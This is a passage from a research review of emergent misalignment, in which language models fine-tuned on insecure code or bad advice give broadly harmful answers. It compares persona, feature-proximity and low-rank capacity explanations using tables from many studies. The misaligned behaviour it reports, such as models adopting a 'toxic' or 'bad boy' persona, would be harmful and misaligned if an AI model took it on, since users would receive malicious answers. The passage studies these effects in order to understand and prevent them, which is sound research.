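Habits that a model applies to every input can also explain puzzling effects on benchmarks. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for Llama 3.2 3B on each of nine datasets and tested every adapter on ten tasks. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems and on sentiment classification for two collections of reviews.

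| Adapter's training data | GSM8K (mathematics) | Flipkart (product reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 63.6% | 51.5% |
| Code | 19.2% | 70.9% | 51.2% |
| Mathematics | 45.0% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| Logical inference | 9.3% | 5.9% | 53.5% |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6% | 92.7% | 77.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0% | 40.0% | 69.1% |

Krishna and colleagues found that training on code nearly doubled a model's score in mathematics, but training on mathematics slightly lowered its score in code. Training on Amazon reviews made the model worse at the similar task of Flipkart reviews. Similarity of topic or style predicted these effects poorly. The researchers instead point to the length of the training answers, the balance of labels and sensitivity to certain grammatical cues. For instance, the code answers were closer in length to GSM8K solutions than the answers in Goat,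 a dataset of short arithmetic problems, were. Code training raised the GSM8K score by 9.4 points, and Goat training raised it by 3.6.

Some of the most extreme results probably occur because models keep using labels from an earlier task. In the inference task, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Only the "neutral" label also applies to Flipkart reviews, and 4.9% of those reviews are neutral. A model that kept using the inference labels would therefore score about 5%, close to the 5.9% observed.

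On PAWS, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, an apparent gain may also reflect a different default answer rather than a better understanding of paraphrases. The original model scored 46.3%, two adapters scored 44.55%, and a third scored 55.45%, a gain of about nine points. The two adapter scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the first two adapters always gave one answer and the third always gave the other.

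Such habits are side effects that matter to anyone who uses the model, but they can arise without thousands of features being disturbed. Krishna and colleagues did not examine features or fully fine-tuned models, so their results cannot show that superposition or low rank caused these habits.

### One direction per matrix

A very small update can also have broad effects that the developer wants. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with step-by-step solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the original model, but it recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

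| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter plausibly made the model use abilities it already had, for example by checking its work more often. So few parameters and examples are unlikely to have taught it mathematics and science from scratch. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a direction for backtracking (reconsidering a previous step) in a model that had not had any reasoning training.

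The adapter had one input direction for each of the seven adapted matrices in each of 64 layers, 448 in total, and these worked together. Removing the parts in the attention matrices lowered performance but left the model better than the original. Removing the parts in the other matrices did much more damage and left the model worse than the original on one benchmark. Steering the model with individual directions gave inconclusive results. The directions had little noticeable effect until the researchers amplified them to more than 50 times their normal strength, and then the model tended to produce "Wait" and backtrack.

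Many of these directions also responded to more than one thing. An automated classifier judged only 22% of them to have a single clear meaning. An SAE trained on all 448 signals found about 2,000 features, 62% of which had a clear meaning. The adapter therefore seems to have carried more distinct signals than it had directions. Some of the mixed responses may be useful, while others may be interference that doesn't affect later layers. Ward and colleagues did not measure the adapter's effect on tasks unrelated to reasoning, where harmful interference would be easiest to detect.

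## Feature proximity as an explanation of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the main test of the fourth premise, that disturbed features cause broad changes in behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

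*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contains a security flaw. In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The effect therefore depends on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself.

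Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with open-ended questions. The eight they used most include "hey I feel bored", "How do I make a quick buck?" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Later studies often use other questions and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable.

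Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct advice caused none. The "model organisms" of Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduce the effect in simpler settings, including models with only 0.5 billion parameters and a single rank-one LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. Some of the 14-billion-parameter organisms gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. A rank-one adapter on one matrix writes to a single output direction, so one direction can be enough to cause broad misalignment.

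### The spillover derivation

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) attributes emergent misalignment to superposition. It proposes that features for insecure code lie close to features for toxic text, so strengthening the insecure-code features also strengthens the toxic-text features.

Their derivation has two steps. Suppose that fine-tuning moves an activation by an amount α along the direction of the target feature:

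Δh ≈ αf_target

The reading of any other feature j then changes by

fⱼ · Δh ≈ α(fⱼ · f_target)

The change is proportional to the overlap between the two features. This resembles the leak calculated earlier, which made an update respond to the wrong inputs, but here the effect is to make the update's output look like the wrong feature.

The derivation does not involve the rank of the update. A rank-one adapter, full fine-tuning or a constant vector added to the activations could all produce the same Δh. So even if the account is correct, it supports only the fourth premise, not the fifth, which is that low rank makes the side effects worse.

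The derivation also doesn't explain why activations should move towards insecure code when a user says they feel bored, because it uses the gradient on the training examples, which are all code. A constant shift on every input, like the one Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models, would explain this.

If such a shift exists, it should most strengthen the features closest to insecure code, which are presumably other coding features. The model should then sometimes answer ordinary questions with code. It does this often enough that the judge's instructions include a separate label for Python code unrelated to the question. However, the model would also do this if fine-tuning had simply taught it to write code.

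### Evidence from five models

Minegishi and colleagues tested their account by fine-tuning five open models on secure and insecure code with rank-32 LoRA adapters. In one pair of examples, the secure program lets only a file's owner read it, while the insecure one gives every user full access.

They then used SAEs to find the 100 features most strongly correlated with each of three categories: secure code, insecure code and toxic text. For each code feature, they found the most similar toxic feature, then averaged the similarities of these pairs. None of the original models gave any misaligned answers.

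| Model | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

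In every model, insecure code was closer to toxic text and caused more misaligned answers. Incorrect advice about health, careers and law followed the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B. The incorrect advice had a similarity to toxic text of 0.25 to 0.28, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice, and caused 297 to 419 misaligned answers, compared with 30 to 41.

Similarity is much worse at predicting which models become most misaligned. It correctly orders the three Gemma models, but across all five models its correlation with the number of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code is 0.03. Llama has by far the highest similarity, yet it gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. The spillover account could be consistent with this if α, the distance that training moves the activations, differed between models, but nobody has measured α.

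Feature proximity has a harder time explaining the results for secure code. Fine-tuning on secure code made Gemma-2 2B, the smallest model, give 56 misaligned answers with a similarity of 0.047, while insecure code made Llama give only 35 with a similarity of 0.303. Something other than proximity to toxic features must therefore cause many of Gemma's misaligned answers.

Minegishi and colleagues also tracked Gemma-2 2B's activations during training. The activations became more similar to both the insecure-code and the toxic features as misaligned answers became more common. This fits their account, but almost any explanation that involves toxic features would predict the same result.

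Their most practical result comes from filtering the training data. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed half of the mixture in different ways, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.70 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.77 |
| Half chosen by a language-model judge removed | 59 | 1.82 |
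| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.76 |

Removing the examples closest to toxic features cut misaligned answers by about a third. In Gemma-2 9B, the number fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 when examples were removed at random. But removing examples chosen by a judge left only two more misaligned answers than the feature-based method, and counts of this size can easily vary by seven or eight by chance. The judge also had unsuitable instructions, which were to look for code involving violence, sexual content or criminal planning and to ignore code that was merely badly written.

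The filter might have worked just by identifying the insecure examples. Gemma-2 2B gave 57 misaligned answers after filtering, close to the 56 it gave after training on secure code alone. However, the filtered model had slightly lower perplexity on insecure code than the model trained on a random half of the data, which is some evidence against this explanation. In either case, the filter's usefulness does not show that feature proximity causes misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational, since they did not move features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

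### How much overlap chance would produce

The measured similarities can help separate incidental from learned overlap. Minegishi and colleagues kept the best of 100 matches for each feature, so the typical overlap of 1/√d between random directions is too low a baseline. The best of 100 random matches averages about 2.5/√d. The table, an original calculation, compares this chance level with their results.

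| Model | Dimensions | Similarity expected by chance | Secure code, relative to chance | Insecure code, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 0.052 | 0.9 times | 4.0 times |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 0.042 | 1.1 times | 4.1 times |
| Gemma-2 27B | 4,608 | 0.037 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.039 | 1.1 times | 7.7 times |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2,880 | 0.047 | 1.6 times | 3.6 times |

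Secure-code features are about as close to toxic-text features as random directions would be, particularly in the smaller Gemma models and Llama. Insecure-code features are much closer. In Gemma-2 2B, their average best match is 0.209, whereas the largest overlap among the roughly 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 random directions would be about 0.12. Crowding alone cannot explain this difference, so the overlap must be mostly learned.

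Bad data make GPT-4o, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models malicious in similar ways, which supports the same conclusion. Incidental overlaps should differ from model to model, so if they caused the effect, insecure code might make one model malicious and make another write constantly about gardening.

Minegishi and colleagues' explanation for the proximity also involves learned overlap. They suggest that models learn to represent insecure code and offensive language similarly because people often discuss insecure code in informal forums, where offensive language is common. Their account is quite different from the worry behind nielsrolf's question, which is that an update disturbs features unrelated to the task.

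An even simpler explanation for the overlap could be that some features appear on both the insecure-code list and the toxic list. Minegishi and colleagues do not mention removing shared features, each of which would have a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. In Gemma-2 2B, 17 shared features out of 100 would raise the average from the chance level to 0.209 even if all the other matches were random. Shared features are plausible because of how the researchers built the code lists. After each example, they asked the model to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the features at the last token. A general feature for "this is bad" could be active at that token for insecure code and also on toxic text, but it would not appear on the secure-code list.

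One pattern suggests a role for crowding. In the three Gemma models, the similarity for insecure code falls as the models get wider, staying at about four times the chance level. An overlap that depended only on meaning would have no obvious reason to shrink. Crowding might therefore affect how large a learned overlap becomes, as it did for correlated features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. This evidence is weak because it comes from three models in one family, and Llama's ratio is nearly twice as high.

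The size of the overlap matters more once thresholds are included. The constant shift of length 2 from the earlier example would falsely activate a toxic feature on about 30% of inputs if the overlap were 0.209, but on only about 0.4% if it were 0.047.

### A shared persona direction

Wang and colleagues propose a different mechanism. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, strengthening the representation of a malicious character makes those answers more likely and so reduces the training loss. The character also behaves badly in other situations, which makes the misalignment broad.

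In the spillover account, toxic features become stronger only because they lie near the target, whereas in the persona account, training strengthens them because they help with the task.

To look for such features, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. The feature that caused misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

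Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward it for incorrect answers. A reward contains much less information than a written example, which suggests that the model already represented the broader behaviour. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

The toxic persona feature explains only part of emergent misalignment. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make its answers less accurate. This is a problem for the theory, because most of the datasets trained models to give incorrect answers. Other features, including one for satire, increased factual errors, so training may strengthen a mixture of personas.

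Smaller models have similar features. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and compared the average change in activations with each model's SAE features. In Llama, ten features related to misalignment had cosine similarities of 0.079 to 0.134 with this change. The best match among 131,072 random directions should reach only about 0.07, so these overlaps are unlikely to be accidental.

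Even so, the ten features would account for only about 11% of the squared length of the change if they were perpendicular to one another. Removing them substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Arditi and Chen were surprised that the features also became stronger, though by less, after training on good medical advice. Some of the change may therefore come from fine-tuning in general.

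Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used better controls in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four models on matched sets of good and bad advice, so comparing the two versions of each model removes changes that come only from learning about the subject of the advice. The bad advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the good advice produced at most 0.42%.

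They then selected about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of the features that had changed most. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature to the model trained on good advice made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In three models, they also tested random features from the same strongly changed group, which produced an average misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, against 2% to 5% for the selected features. A large change in a feature is therefore not enough to cause misalignment, because the feature's meaning also matters.

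Only 7% to 27% of the SAE features showed any change in these models. This doesn't rule out the idea that fine-tuning disturbs nearly every feature, because the test used just 44 prompts, and most SAE features would be inactive on so few. SAEs also set weak readings to zero, so they would miss many small disturbances.

Misalignment may come from weakening good features as well as strengthening bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that weakened more than any other in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Vetter and colleagues similarly reduced misalignment in Llama from 22.9% to 1.7% by strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role. The spillover derivation concerns harmful features that gain strength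 and does not address the weakening of good features.

### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

The persona account leaves open why a model does not learn to be bad only at coding, or only at medicine. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that the broad solution is easier for the optimiser to find than the narrow one.

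A small calculation made for this report shows how this could happen. Suppose that the activations on all prompts share a component of length 5, and that those on medical prompts also have a perpendicular component of length 2. The update learned in training must add a shift of size 1 along the persona direction whenever the prompt is medical.

| Update | Norm | Shift on medical prompts | Shift on other prompts |
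|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Restricted to medical prompts | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The smallest update responds mainly to the shared component because that component is larger, so on non-medical prompts it still has 86% of its full effect. An update restricted to medical prompts cannot respond to the shared component, which makes its norm 2.7 times as large. Weight decay and short training runs would both favour the broad update, and no training example would penalise it.

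The broad effect in this example comes from what different prompts have in common. The example contains no superposition, since its two components are perpendicular. Low rank is not responsible either, since both updates have rank one.

A related prediction is that fine-tuning should affect prompts more if their activations resemble those of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* with 822 prompts from real chatbot users. For each prompt, they measured how far its activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness.

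Prompts closer to the fine-tuning dataset received more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because each data point averages the scores of up to 20 prompts and the reported correlations use the best layer for each model. But in the original models, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern mostly comes from fine-tuning. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the advice datasets, which may explain part of the result for those datasets, but not for insecure code.

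*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, found a similar pattern in activations. The more the activations of test prompts overlapped with those of training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. The relationship nearly vanished when they replaced the training directions with random ones. This suggests that overlap between inputs helps determine where the effects of training appear, even if incidental overlap between feature directions does not determine what those effects are.

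### Where the spillover and persona accounts differ

The two accounts can overlap. If insecure code and toxic text have similar representations because both suggest a malicious author, the proximity that Minegishi and colleagues measured may reflect a persona. Several tests can still distinguish a shared persona direction from spillover that depends on the training topic.

The security-course version of the dataset contains the same code as the original, so it should cause about as much misalignment if the cause is spillover from features of the code itself. The persona account predicts less misalignment, because writing flawed code for a lesson is not malicious. Betley and colleagues found less, which favours the persona account.

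Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, with mixed results. On identical code, the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly when the code had no educational purpose. After training, however, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5–8.0%, against 1.8–5.2%). The first step on ordinary chat data pushed in the same general direction, and more strongly than insecure code did, so most of this initial push has little to do with malicious intent.

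Training on different kinds of bad data should change a model in similar ways if a single shared persona causes the misalignment, but in different ways if spillover from each dataset's topic causes it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found a model's misalignment direction by comparing its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Li and colleagues report that the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

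Those datasets all consisted of bad advice. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of data, including unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing the content.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Similarity of misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
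| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The directions agreed across topics but not across formats. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%. No single misalignment direction therefore works for every dataset. This counts against the simplest persona account, but it does not favour spillover, because the directions agreed across medical advice and musical taste, which have little in common.

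Li and colleagues go further and reject the persona explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with original models instructed to act evil, and found that only the fine-tuned models became consistently more harmful on prompts near the training data. This shows that fine-tuning does not activate the same evil persona for every prompt, but it doesn't rule out a persona that is active to different degrees on different prompts, as the calculation with shared prompt components would suggest.

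Minegishi and colleagues found that bad data and toxic features were closest in early layers. If proximity were the main cause, features in those layers should have strong effects on misalignment. But every feature with which Vetter and colleagues induced misalignment was in a middle layer. Early layers mostly contained features for the prompt's structure.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to strengthen the misalignment features by fine-tuning on web documents. They searched a million documents for those that most strongly activated the features, often stories about villains or accounts of domination. Fine-tuning on these documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. But when the researchers cleaned up documents for three of the features and paired them with suitable questions, fine-tuning on the pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, usually with a large increase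 in incoherent ones.

Training on answers that a language model wrote from the same material produced more misalignment, up to 10.4%, while the fine-tuned model stayed coherent. Making a toxic feature more active is therefore not enough, which is a problem for both accounts. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training must also connect the persona to the assistant's role, for example by showing an assistant giving villainous answers rather than a story about a villain.

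If toxic features only happen to lie near the target, training should be able to avoid them with a slightly larger change. By the formula for protecting a single feature, avoiding a direction with an overlap of 0.209 increases the squared norm of the required change by only 4.6%, and avoiding one with Llama's overlap of 0.303 increases it by about 10%. But if the persona itself helps the model produce the bad answers, blocking it should make the narrow task much harder to learn. Experiments that remove a direction during training can test these predictions.

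## Whether low rank makes narrow training generalise more broadly

At a fixed norm, low rank does not increase the total disturbance of other features. It could still make narrow training generalise more broadly, because a low-rank update might lack the capacity to build the narrow skill that the training data require. Training might instead strengthen an existing broad feature that produces part of the same behaviour.

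*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, proposes the capacity hypothesis as an explanation of emergent misalignment. Under this hypothesis, LoRA limits how far a model can develop new features for writing insecure code, so the model amplifies a malicious persona it already has. Cundy calls this "method-acting".

### How this differs from accidental disturbance

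Under the capacity hypothesis, as in the persona account, the broad change lowers the training loss, whereas an accidental disturbance doesn't help with the training task. The hypothesis also doesn't require superposition, because a model with a separate dimension for every feature could strengthen its persona for the same reason.

Linear algebra alone doesn't produce the predicted effect of rank. Suppose the training data contain ten kinds of security flaw, each requiring a shift of size 1 along its own output direction. The persona direction is the normalised average of those ten directions, so a shift along it makes every flaw slightly more likely. As in the earlier example with medical prompts, all prompts share a component of length 5, and prompts for each kind of flaw add a perpendicular component of length 2.

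| Smallest update that writes to | Rank | Norm | Reduction in squared training error | Persona shift on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persona direction | 1 | 0.06 | 10% | 0.31 |
| One kind of flaw | 1 | 0.47 | 10% | 0.03 |
| All ten kinds of flaw | 10 | 1.50 | 100% | 0.31 |

At rank one, changing the persona is by far the most efficient way to reduce the error by 10%. The rank-ten update adds the narrow skill, but it still shifts unrelated prompts as far along the persona direction as the rank-one update does.

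Misalignment can fall as rank rises only if the narrow skill replaces the persona. That could happen in a language model because the training loss has little gradient on tokens the model already predicts with confidence. If the model learned the flaws quickly through a large update, little gradient would remain to strengthen the persona.

### A peak at intermediate ranks

Cundy predicted that misalignment would be highest at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter would learn nothing and a very large one would learn the narrow skill, as full fine-tuning should. To test this, Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Loss on held-out code fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50 and then fell.

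The peak is weak evidence because the misalignment rate was only around 2%. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one asking the model for a wish. Most others produced little or no misalignment at any rank, and a few showed a different relationship between rank and misalignment. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at the highest ranks, which Cundy acknowledges should not happen if limited capacity were the only cause.

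Part of the fall in misaligned answers at high ranks may come from how they were counted. Models with lower loss answered in code more often, and the judge usually rated code as incoherent, which excluded it from the count. Cundy also had to compress the model to four bits per weight for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in precision as well as rank. Cundy did not have enough memory to test full fine-tuning.

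### LoRA against full fine-tuning on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which Cundy could not do. They fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure examples, once with rank-32 LoRA and once in full, with the same prompts, batch size and number of steps.

Over four seeds, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. LoRA on secure code produced about 0.1%. The base model showed a similar gap on insecure code, with 1.8% after LoRA and 0.1% after full fine-tuning. These are shares of all answers, so they are lower than they would be in studies that exclude incoherent ones.

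When Drake and Eberstadt trained the LoRA adapter with the script and learning rate used for full fine-tuning, it still produced 3.5%. The result did not hold for every seed: one of the four LoRA runs produced only 0.1%.

The gap looks larger than it is because the two models answered in different forms. In another seed, the one studied most closely, the fully fine-tuned model answered in code 702 times out of 800, although none of the questions mentioned programming. The scoring does not count code as misaligned. Of the model's 87 coherent prose answers, 1 was misaligned (1.1%), compared with 6.1% for LoRA. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning reached about the same training loss as LoRA run with the same software, and 6 of its 196 prose answers were misaligned (3.1%).

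Full fine-tuning probably causes less misalignment from insecure code in this model, though a tenfold difference overstates the effect. Drake and Eberstadt also fully fine-tuned the code-specialised version of Qwen and asked it to reason before answering, which raised the share of answers written in prose from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

### Misalignment falls from rank one

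Drake and Eberstadt also trained LoRA adapters of four ranks on the insecure code, with one seed each.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

They interpret this as a trade-off in which, as rank rises, the model learns the narrow skill better and relies less on the persona. It is doubtful that the model learns the skill better, because when they counted only coherent code, 10.3% was insecure at rank 1 and 10.2% at rank 64. The rise in the last column therefore seems to come from the models writing code more often.

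At a given learning rate, the rank-64 adapter also fitted the training data much more closely than the rank-1 adapter, so Drake and Eberstadt repeated both ranks at two other learning rates. They had predicted that rank 1 would always cause more misalignment. The table lists the runs from highest to lowest training loss.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
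|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing. With the runs in this order, the misalignment rate in prose rises to a single peak and then falls. The amount of training explains the results of the six runs about as well as rank does, and Drake and Eberstadt accept that their experiment cannot separate the two.

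Full fine-tuning does not fit the same curve. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints of the fully fine-tuned model, the first after 11 of 750 steps, and never found more than 0.75% misaligned answers. If every model passed through a misaligned phase on the way to a low loss, the early checkpoints should have shown it.

### Why the two rank curves disagree

Cundy's curve rises until about rank 50, while Drake and Eberstadt's falls from rank 1. Learning rate could explain the difference. In the learning-rate experiment, misalignment was higher at rank 64 than at rank 1 when the learning rate was lowest, but lower at the other two rates. Cundy does not mention adjusting the learning rate for each rank, so the smallest adapters may have trained too little to show the effect, which would make the curve start low.

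The models also differed. Cundy used the version of Qwen that specialises in code, which may have needed less help from a persona to write code. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak in smaller general-purpose models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. They ran one seed per rank, and one of their rank-32 seeds had shown almost no misalignment, so the exact shape of either curve is very uncertain.

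### Whether the persona lowers the training loss

The capacity hypothesis holds only if the persona helps with the training task. Drake and Eberstadt tested this before fine-tuning by shifting the instruction-tuned model's activations along the persona direction and measuring how the loss on the training examples changed.

Moving in the persona direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while moving in a random direction had almost no effect. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, or 71% as steep, so most of the benefit was not specific to security flaws. The persona direction may include a feature that helps with both datasets, such as one for their shared prompt format.

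After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope had a magnitude of only 0.004, as the hypothesis predicts if the narrow skill has made the persona redundant. The slopes remained much larger after full fine-tuning on three kinds of harmful advice, and they ranked in the same order as the models' misalignment rates.

| Training data for full fine-tuning | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
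|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four datasets with one seed each cannot establish a rule, but in these results broad misalignment is associated with a persona that remains useful for the task.

The evidence from the weights is less clear. For LoRA on insecure code, the persona direction received 3.7 times as much of the update's squared norm as expected by chance. The ratio was 1.7 for LoRA on secure code and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either dataset. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the LoRA update is strongly concentrated on the persona. However, a random direction in 5,120 dimensions receives about 0.02% of the squared norm, so the persona direction received only about 0.07%. That share could still matter if it shifted every input in the same way.

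They also built a second persona vector from the original model alone, by prompting it to act evil. Adding this vector to the model also caused misalignment, but the LoRA updates were only slightly concentrated on it, if at all (1.0 to 1.5 times chance). The first vector came from LoRA-trained models, which may partly explain why LoRA updates aligned with it.

### Misalignment without a rank limit

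Low rank is not necessary for emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt showed this by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on medical advice.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The fine-tuning method made little difference when models were trained on bad medical advice. To reconcile this with the result for code, Drake and Eberstadt propose that broad misalignment depends on the capacity of the update and the distance between the training task and the persona. In their account, writing insecure code is far from the persona, so a large update can learn it separately. Harmful advice is so close to the persona that learning it leads to broad misalignment at any capacity.

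This account fits the data, but it lacks a good independent measure of distance. The geometric measure barely distinguishes code from medical advice. The account correctly predicted that LoRA on bad medical advice would cause misalignment, but that was a safe prediction because Turner and colleagues had already misaligned models with small adapters trained on harmful text.

Explicit harm in the training data does not explain the difference either. Extreme-sports advice received the highest ratings for explicit harm but caused less than a third as much misalignment as medical advice.

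In smaller models, the effect of rank can reverse. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Misalignment rose as they increased the LoRA rank from 4 to 128, and full fine-tuning on harmful data produced misalignment rates of 17% to 37%. They also measured how fine-tuning moved activations along seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking. In the harmful runs, the movements under LoRA and full fine-tuning had cosine similarities of at least 0.91, so the two methods seem to have changed these models in much the same way.

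Varying the difficulty of the task, instead of the size of the update, also tests the hypothesis. If a model makes a broad change because the narrow skill is hard to learn, harder tasks should spread misalignment further. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the opposite with a small model trained on artificial sequences. Among six tasks, those the model had learned better before fine-tuning spread misalignment more widely. This is only indirect evidence, because a "misaligned" answer in that experiment is an arbitrary alternative output and the model has no malicious persona to strengthen.

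### Blocking the persona during training

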